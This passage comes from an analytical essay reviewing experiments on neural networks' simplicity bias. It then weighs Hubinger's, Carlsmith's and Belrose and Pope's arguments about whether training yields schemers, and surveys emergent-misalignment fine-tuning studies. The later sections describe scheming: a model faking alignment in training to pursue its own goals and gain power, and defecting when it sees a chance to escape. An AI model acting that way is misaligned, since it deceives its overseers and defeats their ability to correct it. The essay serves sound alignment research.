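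A test with images gave the same result. Each image had a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy and relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

This result counts against the idea that gradient descent prefers wide margins. The margin of a boundary that uses many features of similar width grows with the square root of their number, so using 50 would give about seven times the margin of using one. The networks instead learned a boundary with the narrow margin. Shah and colleagues also proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one three-band feature and noise. The weights on the linear feature grew large while those on the three-band feature hardly changed, even if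 the linear feature had a much smaller margin.

The preference could also reduce accuracy on data from the same source as the training set. In another dataset, the linear feature was uninformative in 10% of examples, so a rule based on it was right 95% of the time, while a rule based on any of the seven-band features was always right. The networks still used only the linear feature and got 94% to 95% of the test examples right. Searching over step sizes, batch sizes and other SGD settings did not help.

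These experiments show a strong preference, but they don't establish that the networks preferred simplicity. In the three-band feature, one class has the middle band and the other has both outer bands. If the outer bands are equally common, the feature has the same average value in both classes, so it has no linear correlation with the label. Small weights then receive almost no signal from it early in training. The linear feature was the simplest and also had the strongest early signal. In the digit-and-pixel experiment, the simpler feature had the weaker signal, and SGD learned the stronger feature first.

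Later work has made the finding more precise and limited it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave a general definition of a simple function for networks with one hidden layer, as one that depends only on a low-dimensional projection of the input. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, found that the bias can do harm even when there is no obvious shortcut. A network trained on a balanced dataset may still do worse on one group because that group's examples are more complex for that network. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam weakens the bias without removing it.

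### The price of a longer rule

None of this explains when a network should give up a simple cue for a better one. Marty and colleagues proposed an answer in March 2026, based on data compression. Suppose someone wants to send the labels of a dataset to a person who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit a rule and then whatever information is needed to correct its predictions. With N examples, the total cost in bits is

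cost = (length of the rule) + N × (average bits per label, given the rule)

Encoding a label takes log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability the rule assigned to that label. It therefore takes no bits when the rule is certain and correct, and one bit when the rule assigns the label probability 1/2.

Suppose a shortcut needs 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per example to encode, while a better rule needs 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The better rule is 1,000 bits longer but saves 0.4 bits per example, so it gives a shorter total description once there are more than 1,000 / 0.4 = 2,500 examples.

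| Training examples | Total cost with the shortcut (bits) | Total cost with the longer rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 1,110 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 2,500 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 2,100 |

The hypothesis is that networks behave like a sender who always picks the shortest message. If so, a fixed preference for short rules would produce different behaviour at different dataset sizes.

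Testing this requires the length of a rule in bits. Marty and colleagues estimated it by training networks on data where only one feature was informative. They trained on more and more examples, and each time measured how many more bits the network needed to encode the next labels than a fully trained network would need. The sum of these differences is the estimated length. If a network could only guess for its first 1,000 examples and made no errors after that, the estimate would be about 1,000 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

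Their benchmark used images of handwritten digits, and the task was to say whether the digit was at least 5. The images came from two sources. In one, low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were reversed. In some experiments each image also carried a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels drawn from a set of patterns specific to its source. A network that had memorised the patterns could identify the source and then read the label from the colour.

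In one setting there were no watermarks and 75% of the images came from one source, so colour alone predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, and encoding each label given the colour took about 0.81 bits. The digit's shape always predicted the label correctly but took longer to learn. Networks used colour when they had few examples and shape when they had many. In another setting the sources were equally common, which made colour useless without the watermark. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy. With 50 patterns for each source, networks relied on shape when they had an intermediate amount of data and on the watermark when they had more.

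The researchers then varied the reliability of each cue and the number of watermark patterns. Across all these versions, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched cues correlated at 0.976, and most pairs were close to equal. The networks switched more gradually than an ideal sender would, and used both cues for a while.

In this account, more data doesn't always lead to a more reliable rule. The watermark rule fails on images from a new source with unfamiliar patterns, so the networks trained on the most data were the least suited to such images. Up to a point, the bias towards simple rules protected networks from this failure.

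The account also fits the experiment in which networks preferred a linear feature that was right 95% of the time. That feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so describing the labels with it needs an extra 0.1 bits per example. Networks can learn the seven-band features alone from N examples, which shows that describing their rule takes at most about N bits, but it would have to take less than 0.1 × N bits for networks to prefer it. The account therefore predicts that Shah and colleagues' networks would have switched to the seven-band features with more data, at most roughly ten times as much.

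Defining a rule's length by how quickly the network learns it carries some risk of circularity, as does Carlsmith's trivial simplicity. But the prediction could have failed, because the researchers measured each cue alone and then predicted what would happen when the cues competed. The result is good evidence that networks trade off a rule's length against its errors, but weaker evidence about simplicity in any sense that doesn't depend on the network. The experiments used only small fully connected networks, trained with a version of Adam and a weight penalty.

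### Parities of hidden bits

Paren (*Sometimes less is more*, 2026) compared how two architectures handle features of controlled difficulty. Each feature was a string of d bits, and the label was the parity of a hidden half of those bits. A 16-bit string has 12,870 possible halves, so specifying the right one takes fewer than 14 bits of information, but a network has to find it from examples. Longer strings make the feature harder to learn. Paren could also make a feature less reliable by having it give the wrong label in a chosen share of examples.

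A fully connected network and a small transformer, normally trained for 10,000 steps, both learned the parity of 8 bits out of 16 perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. Many other functions fit those examples, so some bias must have favoured the parity. It can't have been a preference for low sensitivity, because this parity has an average sensitivity of 8, the same as a typical random function of 16 bits. A preference for short programs would favour the parity, and parities are the functions on which sensitivity and program length differ most as measures of simplicity.

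With 80,000 examples, the fully connected network could reliably learn parities of up to 22 bits, but the transformer got worse with more data. The table shows the transformer's accuracy on an 18-bit parity, in percent, first with training fixed at 10,000 steps and then with steps proportional to the number of examples.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test | Proportional steps: training / test |
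|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 / 53.7 | 81.7 / 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 / 75.7 | 86.7 / 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 / 54.9 | 79.2 / 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 / 50.1 | 100 / 100 |
| 240,000 | not run | 100 / 100 |
| New examples at every step | 50.0 / 50.0 | not run |

With 2,400 examples, the transformer memorised the data. With 80,000, it couldn't fit the data in 10,000 steps, but it could in 100,000. The two columns for 8,000 examples both used 10,000 steps, so the difference between them gives an idea of how much results vary from run to run.

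Paren argues that varied data slows the transformer down even when the number of steps grows in proportion. On a 22-bit parity, the transformer's training accuracy fell from 90.4% with 24,000 examples to 77.1% with 240,000, but its test accuracy rose from 59.7% to 70.2%. The smaller dataset is easier to memorise, so the higher training accuracy doesn't show that the transformer was closer to finding the parity.

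The transformer did better than the fully connected network with unreliable features but worse with long ones. In one experiment, the longer of five features were more reliable, ranging from 4 bits long and 60% reliable to 12 bits long and 100% reliable. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached about 78% test accuracy, well above any of the fully connected networks, most of which had memorised the data. With much more data, the fully connected networks did better.

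Another experiment gave networks five short, weak features that were each right 60% of the time and one longer feature that was always right. A majority vote among the five would be right only about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples and 100,000 steps, both architectures fitted the training data but failed to use the reliable feature once it had 10 or more bits. When the weak features had only 2 bits each, the networks could use a reliable feature of up to 12 bits. The simplest weak features therefore did the least harm, which is the opposite of what one would expect if networks simply relied on the simplest feature. A possible reason is that shorter weak features leave fewer irrelevant bits to search through.

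The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and the networks also differed in step size and regularisation. Both used versions of Adam instead of plain SGD, which is known to do badly on parity. The results therefore reflect the biases of two complete training recipes.

### Training on corrupted inputs

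In *Trapped by simplicity*, which Paren builds on, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a case where a transformer's tolerance of noise stops it from learning the right function. They computed each label from a clean bit string, flipped each bit with some probability, and trained the network to predict the label from the corrupted string. They then tested it on clean strings.

Corruption can change which rule predicts best. Suppose the label is 1 only when two particular bits are both 1, and each bit then has a 30% chance of being flipped. If both bits are 1 in the corrupted string, the chance that both were originally 1 is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the best prediction is 0, as it is for every other string. A network that predicts as well as possible on the corrupted data will always output 0, and will be wrong on a quarter of clean strings.

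Parity and majority on an odd number of bits are exceptions, because the rule that produced the labels is also the best rule for corrupted inputs. Transformers learned these functions well. Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each noise level, using 2,000 examples. The target was the majority of three or five of the 20 to 50 input bits. At modest noise levels, the median transformer beat the best LSTM.

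The researchers proved that, for a random function of many bits, the best rule for corrupted inputs has lower average sensitivity than the function itself. By their formula, if each bit has a 30% chance of flipping, the rule's average sensitivity is roughly half the function's. They then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on corrupted data and overfitted little, but for most functions they did badly on clean data.

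That alone is not evidence of a simplicity bias, because any learner that minimises its errors on corrupted data would do the same. So the researchers constructed a function for which a much less sensitive rule was almost exactly as accurate on the corrupted data, so that minimising errors would hardly favour either one. Transformers converged on the less sensitive rule. LSTMs also failed to learn the function, but they memorised the training data instead.

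When the researchers added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, the transformers learned the correct function. This is strong evidence that a preference for low sensitivity had kept them from learning it, since changing only that preference fixed the problem. But the reward worked only within a narrow range of strengths, and it usually failed when the simpler rule was clearly more accurate on the corrupted data. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the effect also required high noise levels that may be rare in real datasets.

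### Learning the activation function

An activation function is the curve that each unit applies to its summed input, such as the ReLU. Teney and colleagues changed networks' inductive biases by searching for better curves. They represented each curve as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve the network's performance on held-out data. Each round began with new starting weights so that the curve would also work in other training runs.

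On four standard image classification datasets, the new activation functions were hardly better than the ReLU. A search that began from the ReLU ended close to the GELU, a smoothed version already in wide use. The ReLU's bias seems well suited to such tasks, probably because researchers spent years choosing designs that did well on them.

The results changed when the network had to output the class of the same images as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten labels. The new curves were now clearly better, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions, as measured by the total rise and fall of their output between training examples. The new curves also helped on 16 tabular datasets, where ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees. In a table, a small change in one entry, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly.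 Simple functions worked better on some of these datasets, and complex functions worked better on others.

They also tested arithmetic with remainders, a common setting for grokking. On addition modulo 27, networks with a suitable curve learned about ten times faster than ReLU networks, and the long delay before generalisation almost disappeared. A single curve tuned on 22 such tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy across them, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

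The most direct test of the preference used images that combined a digit with a photograph, either of which gave the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit, and their accuracy was at chance when only the photograph was informative. Teney and colleagues found one activation function that shifted networks towards the photograph and another that shifted them towards the digit. The search for each function used held-out images in which only the desired cue worked, so someone had to know in advance which cue was right. With enough training, even the networks whose activation function favoured the photograph came to rely mainly on the digit.

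Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the architecture and is not an inevitable effect of SGD. When they randomly changed the parameters of their best network on one of the tables, the resulting networks computed even more complex functions. This suggests that complex functions are common in that architecture's parameter space, as we would expect under the sampling reading. Their results show that the architecture can change the preference under the same training method. But it is not the only cause, because the preference also changed in experiments with Adam and Muon that kept the architecture fixed, and the drift back to the digit happened during training.

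### Larger image classifiers

Most of these networks were small, but *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, from September 2025, tested versions of the image-and-caption model CLIP. It defines a strong simplicity bias as high sensitivity to gradual changes in an image relative to fine detail. The researchers adjusted this bias by smoothing the ReLUs in two convolutional networks and by rescaling some internal signals in a transformer.

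With more smoothing, the bias of the smaller convolutional network rose from 1.59 to 2.39 on their measure. Its average accuracy on CIFAR10 and two newer test sets with the same classes rose from 90.7% to 92.1%. But its accuracy fell from 41.2% to 26.6% under PGD, an attack that uses the gradient to find small changes to an image that cause errors. Making the transformer more complex raised its accuracy under the same attack from 21.7% to 32.5%.

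Shah and colleagues had suggested that extreme simplicity bias could explain both vulnerability to attacks and failure on shifted data. In these larger networks, a stronger bias made most gradient-based attacks more effective but improved accuracy on the shifted versions of CIFAR10. This counts against the idea that one bias explains both weaknesses, though the two studies measure simplicity differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

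On photographs from wildlife cameras, less smoothing worked best. The researchers think such photographs require more attention to detail, and that the transformer, which starts with a stronger bias, needs a weaker one for this task. The evidence for the claim about the transformer is thin, because its score on wildlife photographs unlike those in training rose from 24.7 to about 26.6 whether they strengthened the bias or weakened it.

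### Whether the preference is general

The compression account is the best attempt to defend a general preference for simplicity, because it explains why the same network might use a shortcut with 1,000 examples and a better rule with 10,000. It assumes that training finds the rule that compresses the data best. Paren's transformer violated this assumption when it was trained for too few steps, since more data made it learn less. A defender can reasonably answer that training had not finished, and that with more steps the transformer mostly improved as data increased.

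The differences between architectures are harder to reconcile with a general preference for simple functions. A 22-bit parity has the same short program whichever network is learning it, yet the fully connected network learned it from 80,000 examples while the transformer did not, even with ten times as many steps. The transformer had the advantage when features were unreliable and data was scarce. If simplicity is a single ranking of functions, these networks do not all prefer the functions at the top of it. The general claim can still hold if a rule's length means the number of examples a particular network needs to learn it, but the ranking then has to be measured again for every architecture and training method. Each measurement requires a dataset in which only the rule in question predicts the labels. Such a dataset is easy to build for colours and watermarks, but much harder to build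 for most of what a language model learns.

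## From simple functions to simple goals: the arguments about scheming

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later for goals of its own. During training it gives the same answers as a model that wants what its developers want, so the data cannot favour either one. Which one training produces therefore depends on the inductive bias, as it did when a network could use either colour or shape. If SGD favours simplicity, and schemers are simpler than other models, training should tend to produce schemers. But the experiments described so far measured the simplicity of functions, while this argument depends on the simplicity of goals.

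### Hubinger's argument from simplicity

The best-known version comes from a talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He assumes that developers will eventually train models on tasks so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what they want. He considers three kinds of model that would do well. An internally aligned model has the developers' goal built into it. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model, his term for a schemer, has a different long-term goal and behaves as the developers want until it can pursue that goal.

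He compares them to three people who follow the Bible, an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell.

The argument has five steps:

1. Among algorithms that do equally well in training, SGD tends to return the one with the shortest description.
2. A model's description has three parts: a model of the world, a procedure for finding plans, and a goal.
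3. Every model that does well needs much the same world model and planning procedure, so the descriptions differ mainly in the length of the goal.
4. An internally aligned model has to contain the developers' whole goal, and a corrigibly aligned one has to contain a precise account of where to find it. A schemer can have any long-term goal, so training can give it the simplest one available.
5. As the developers' goal gets more complicated, the descriptions of the aligned models get longer, but the schemer's does not. For a complicated enough goal, the schemer is the simplest model.

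Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world model and planning procedure take a million bits to describe, the developers' goal takes 60 and the simplest long-term goal takes 20. The schemer's description is then only 0.004% shorter than that of a model with the developers' goal. But if training returned each algorithm with probability proportional to 2^−K, where K is the length of its description in bits, the schemer would be 2^40, or about a trillion, times as likely.

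Hubinger argues that a schemer needn't be more complicated just because it has to know the developers' goal as well as its own. It can work out what the developers want from its world model each time it acts, instead of storing that knowledge a second time. This takes computing time but doesn't lengthen the schemer's description. A bias towards fast algorithms would therefore count against schemers, and Hubinger sees some hope in this, though not much.

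Hubinger doubts it mainly because of a pattern called double descent. As networks get bigger, their error on new data often falls, rises to a peak near the size at which they can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. Hubinger treats the smallest network that fits as the one a bias towards speed would pick, and it generalises worst on the curve he shows. He predicts that developers who want good generalisation will move away from speed and towards simplicity. But the smallest network that fits also has the fewest parameters, and Carlsmith's preferred measure of simplicity counts parameters. By that measure, the same curve would seem to be evidence against simplicity too.

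### Whether training always ends in the same place

The first step of the argument assumes what Hubinger calls low path dependence, which means that similar training runs converge on essentially the same solution whatever happens early on. Under high path dependence, similar runs can produce very different models, depending on what each model learns first. A model's overall simplicity then matters less than how easily training can reach it, one improvement at a time.

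He finds some evidence for each. Grokking suggests low path dependence, because the network eventually learns the exact algorithm. So does the Oxford group's finding that trained networks resemble random draws. As evidence for high path dependence, he cites a study of BERT, an early language model, in which copies fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised in completely different ways. He also cites reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and the same setup can succeed on one run and learn almost nothing on the next. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence, and he regarded the two as ends of a continuum.

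In later experiments by Das and her co-authors, the accuracy of image networks depended heavily on the scale of the starting weights under some training recipes and hardly at all under others. An estimate of path dependence for one recipe may therefore not hold for another.

### How much a simple goal could save

Carlsmith accepts Hubinger's picture for the sake of argument and estimates how much shorter a schemer's description could be. Suppose a language model has about a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them, or 10 billion, to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose own goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model's capacity.

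Even that is too generous, because a schemer needs a concept of honesty to fake it. The schemer and the honest model both already have the concept in their world models, and the honest one only needs to use it as a goal. Carlsmith compares this to a mind that understands both pleasure and wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect, impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but he sees no clear reason why it should take more to pursue.

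That leaves the bits needed to point to a concept the model already has. Suppose the world model keeps its concepts in a numbered list. The number 15 takes 4 bits to write and the number 125,355 takes 17, so concepts near the top of the list take fewer bits to point to. If the developers' goal is number 12,634, and some goal that would lead to scheming is among the first 100, pointing to the schemer's goal takes at least 7 fewer bits. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to run the simplicity argument, although he doesn't take the list seriously as a description of real models.

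He then puts a rough upper limit on the saving. If the model has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15, a 50-bit number is enough to identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity. The limit assumes that the simplest goal for a non-schemer is about as easy to specify as the average concept. A goal that combined several concepts could take more parameters to specify.

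Whether 50 bits is a small saving depends on what "selects" means. If training favours compact algorithms because they free parameters for other work, 50 parameters out of a trillion are negligible. If training samples algorithms with probability proportional to 2^−K, an advantage of 50 bits makes a schemer about 10^15 times as likely. Hubinger takes the second view. In his talk he said that a 10-bit disadvantage for honest models would be manageable, while a 10,000-bit disadvantage might require a fundamentally different way of training. Carlsmith can treat the saving as tiny because he declines to assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity.

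But if 50 bits mattered that much, so would any other difference of 50 bits. Carlsmith doubts that models would differ only in their goals. A schemer has to reason about how training will treat it and when to defect, and this may take extra parameters. If that reasoning took 60 bits, it would outweigh the schemer's 50-bit advantage. The choice of programming language would matter too, since it made a difference of about 127 bits in the earlier example. The simplicity argument is therefore strongest on the reading of "selects" that requires the most precise measurements, which nobody has.

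Carlsmith also infers that if SGD selects very strongly for simple goals and the path of training doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal. If that happened to be "maximise hydrogen", even training entirely about gold coins should produce a model with that goal. He is sceptical of this odd prediction. A defender of the argument could say that the model adopts goals more easily if they come up in training, so its goal would involve gold. But the developers' goal and the reward come up in training too, so they should get the same advantage.

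Strong selection for simple goals would also weaken the motive for scheming. A schemer does what training rewards partly to keep its goal from changing. If training keeps replacing its goal with simpler ones anyway, this strategy doesn't protect it, and a model that understood that would have less reason to scheme.

Extending a simplicity bias from beliefs to goals raises another problem. One popular explanation of why the bias helps networks is that patterns in the world tend to be simple, so a learner that prefers simple patterns makes better predictions. Carlsmith points out that, unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no correct goal for a simple goal to match. The bias might still apply to goals as a side effect, but this explanation gives no reason to expect it.

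He concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be very small.

### The counting argument and memorisation

Another argument for expecting schemers, which Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, doesn't depend on simplicity. Many long-term goals could lead a model to scheme, because power is useful for almost all of them, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. So among the possible models that do well, schemers outnumber non-schemers, and other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith relies more on a hazier version, which is only that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out.

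Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their main objection is that the same reasoning implies that networks always memorise. Almost all functions that fit a training set fail on new data, so by this reasoning SGD should nearly always return one that fails.

Belrose and Pope's example is the addition of two four-digit numbers, which has 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers. A network trained on 992 of the questions learned to answer new ones. A function picked uniformly from those that fit the 992 would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering each of the others correctly, so it would get about 5,000 of them right. The share of functions that get more than half of them right is so small that Belrose and Pope's software rounded it to zero.

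This is a larger-scale version of the uniform learner from the seven-input example. Networks generalise even though they are able to fit the training data without doing so. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit the training data almost perfectly but fail elsewhere, by rewarding them for errors on held-out examples. These networks got less than 53% of test examples right, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5%, although the failing networks were often close to its solution in parameter space.

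Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The trouble is that the answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Three ways of drawing the chord give three answers:

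| How to draw the chord | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a random radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

The question has no answer until someone says how the chord is drawn. Similarly, the share of schemers could be quite different depending on whether we count goals, functions or parameter settings, and we need a description of training to know which count is relevant. According to the post, counting still provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how developers actually train models.

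### Counting algorithms instead of functions

Hubinger replied that functions are the wrong thing to count. He argued that a method that predicts memorisation is plainly a bad model of neural networks, so its failure doesn't discredit a better method. He said his own argument concerned algorithms and the parameter settings that implement them.

The evidence on random networks supports part of this reply. Some functions have vastly more parameter settings than others, and Guess and Check, which samples settings, generalises much better than chance. So counting settings need not lead us to predict memorisation. But to reach a conclusion about scheming, someone would have to estimate what share of the settings that do well in training produce schemers. Hubinger agreed that nobody understands parameter space well enough to do this effectively.

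The counts in his talk were much more informal. He said there is essentially one internally aligned model and a huge number of schemers. That can't be a count of parameter settings, because even a single function has an enormous number of them. For example, the units in a layer of 100 can be reordered in about 10^158 ways without changing the function. Belrose answered that the mathematics of very wide random networks would in principle allow a proper count, but that she had never seen anyone use it to argue for scheming.

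Another reply is that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same argument. Suppose each program is a string of 100 random bits. A schemer needs 40 particular bits, which set up the planning and tell the program to pursue whatever goal the other 60 bits describe. Those 60 bits can take any values, so there are 2^60 such programs. A program with the developers' goal needs 70 particular bits, which leaves 30 free and makes 2^30 programs. Saying that the schemer's fixed part is 30 bits shorter is therefore the same as saying that schemers are 2^30 times as numerous. This count doesn't predict memorisation either, because a program that memorises has to list its training answers one by one, which leaves few of its bits free.

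The two forms match in this example because every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For neural networks, the claim that short descriptions go with large numbers of settings is empirical and only partly true. Very common functions are simple, but parity has a short program and is extremely rare. Carlsmith also warns that a large group of schemers doesn't make any particular schemer simple, so simplicity here risks being trivial.

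Carlsmith answered Belrose and Pope with an analogy. Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should think it fairly likely that he ate Chinese food. Now suppose we learn that he spent another day playing golf, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting the options would have misled us about his leisure, but we have still learned almost nothing about his taste in food. Similarly, we may learn little about which goals SGD favours from the fact that it avoids memorising. That fact would be evidence against scheming only if it came from some general preference that schemers violate. The obvious candidate is simplicity, which leads back to Hubinger's argument.

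Belrose and Pope suggest a preference that schemers might violate. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices some subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith answers that a schemer pursues the same goal before and after it notices the sign. Belrose and Pope are describing the function, whose output changes abruptly, while Carlsmith is describing the algorithm, which stays the same.

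Even when applied to the function, a preference for low average sensitivity could penalize a schemer very little if it rarely defects. Suppose a schemer behaves exactly like an honest model unless 20 particular yes/no cues are all present. This exception adds at most 2 × 20 / 2^20, or about 0.00004, to the function's average sensitivity, while a function that copies one input bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

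Belrose and Pope also object to the idea that a model has a separate part that holds its goal. In their view, "goal" is a label that people apply to patterns of behaviour, and training a whole network for a task tends to produce specialised habits. A planner that could pursue any goal would have to keep a lot of information that is useless for its current one. If they are right, the second step of Hubinger's argument fails because there is no separate goal for training to simplify. Carlsmith replied that people have explicit goals that explain their actions, as when someone buys a ticket because they want to go to New York, and that capable models might be similar. Neither side settled the empirical question of how closely today's models resemble either picture.

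Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%. Their objections to the counting argument are strong, but they don't justify a number that low. Refuting an argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it. Being nearly certain that it won't happen requires good evidence that training avoids schemers, which Belrose and Pope discuss only briefly.

### Arguments from the path of training

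Some arguments for scheming rely on neither counting nor overall simplicity. Hubinger describes steps that could lead to a schemer when path dependence is high. Early in training, a model picks up rough substitutes for what its developers want. For example, an agent in CoinRun, a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Meanwhile, the model learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. At some point it understands what the developers want better than its rough goals reflect, and training can improve its score by making it act on that understanding.

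Training can raise the score of a model with rough goals by correcting those goals, but this takes many small changes, each of which helps less than the last. Hubinger thinks it would be easier to extend the goals into the future, so that a goal of getting coins now becomes a goal of getting coins forever. Doing everything the developers reward then serves the model's goal, because it keeps the model in a position to get coins later. The model's score no longer depends on what its goal is, so training no longer pushes the goal toward the correct one.

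Carlsmith's report discusses two arguments of this type. In one, the model happens to acquire a long-term goal before it understands training, and later schemes to protect or pursue it. In the other, training turns the model into a schemer because, of all the goals that would earn full reward, one that leads to scheming is the closest to the model's existing goals. The large number of goals that lead to scheming still helps these arguments, since it makes it more likely that one of them is close to the goals the model already has.

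These arguments depend on which changes gradient descent can make easily, so evidence about the order in which networks learn features is more relevant to them than evidence about random networks. The evidence on learning order comes from features such as bright pixels and handwriting, and it doesn't show whether gradient descent could easily lengthen a goal's time horizon.

The CoinRun agent is the closest thing to a test of how training corrects a goal. Langosco and colleagues (2023) found that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels was enough to fix the agent's behaviour. The agent could have learned another wrong rule that fitted the corrected levels, but it learned to get the coin. This is encouraging evidence that training can correct ordinary mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about scheming, because the agent was far too simple to understand its training, and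 a schemer would pass the corrected levels whatever its goal.

### Broad and narrow misalignment in language models

The most relevant measurements in language models come from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

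The model is in the same position as a network that can use either colour or shape. If the fine-tuning data consists entirely of bad medical advice, "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice" both fit it perfectly. The broad rule is shorter because it has no condition, so broad misalignment looks like evidence that language models prefer short rules. But "bad advice" is a short description only for a model that already has the concept, so length would have to be measured relative to what the model learned before fine-tuning.

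Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow alternative by changing the learning schedule on one fine-tuning task. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned on other topics. This is consistent with the narrow solution being harder to reach, although other schedules or tasks might have produced one. They could also predict how well aligned the model's answer to a question would be after fine-tuning from its internal activity on that question beforehand. The spread of misalignment therefore depends partly on how the original model represents different questions, and a general preference for short rules would not by itself explain this pattern.

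A more direct test would force a model to learn the narrow solution, for example by penalising any change in its answers on other topics, and then compare that solution with the broad one. The comparison could measure efficiency (how low the loss gets for a given size of change to the weights) and stability (how slowly the loss rises when the trained weights are perturbed). If the broad solution did better on both, that could explain why gradient descent finds it and stays there.

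But neither measure would show that the broad solution has a shorter description. Efficiency is a version of small norm, and stability is a version of flatness, so both have the weaknesses of those measures. Such a result would support the useful claim that SGD prefers fine-tuning solutions that need small changes to the weights. Hubinger's argument depends on a different claim, that SGD prefers goals with short descriptions.

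The size and robustness of emergent misalignment are also in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work that found it across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning could make only a rank-1 change to the weights. Measured by rank, a broad change in behaviour can therefore be as simple as possible, but this would favour the simplicity explanation only if a narrow change needed a higher rank. The paper also cites evidence that the measured amount of misalignment shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers or when the threshold changes. The usual score also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper describes the reason for such broad generalisation as contested.

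*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it much more brittle than earlier work suggested. A handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal change accompanying misalignment. If something as superficial as response length can alter the result this much, it will be difficult to use emergent misalignment to test a precise theory of simplicity.

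It is also a different problem from scheming, because the fine-tuned models give harmful answers openly, while a schemer would avoid giving them when anyone was checking. At most, these experiments are evidence about how broadly a language model generalises from narrow data.

### The untested steps from functions to goals

The experiments on random networks counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same outputs, even if they used different methods. Hubinger's first step, however, is about the length of the algorithm inside the network. To test it, researchers would have to find several algorithms that produce the same outputs, measure the length of each, and see which one training produces. They would also need to agree on what counts as the network's algorithm, and Belrose doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a network implements.

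The step from algorithms to goals is harder still. The method that Marty and her co-authors used to estimate the length of a rule needs data that only that rule predicts, so it can't compare the goals of two schemers. A schemer that wants hydrogen and one that wants gold coins give the same answers in training, so neither goal predicts any training data that the other doesn't. Researchers would have to find the goals inside the network and measure them there.

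Finally, the evidence comes mostly from small networks that learned a fixed set of labels. A language model starts its later training from weights that already encode much about the world, so the prior over randomly initialised networks is no longer relevant. In reinforcement learning, the model's actions help determine which situations it is trained on. There is often no fixed set of examples to fit perfectly, and both the sampling and tie-breaking readings are about perfect fits.

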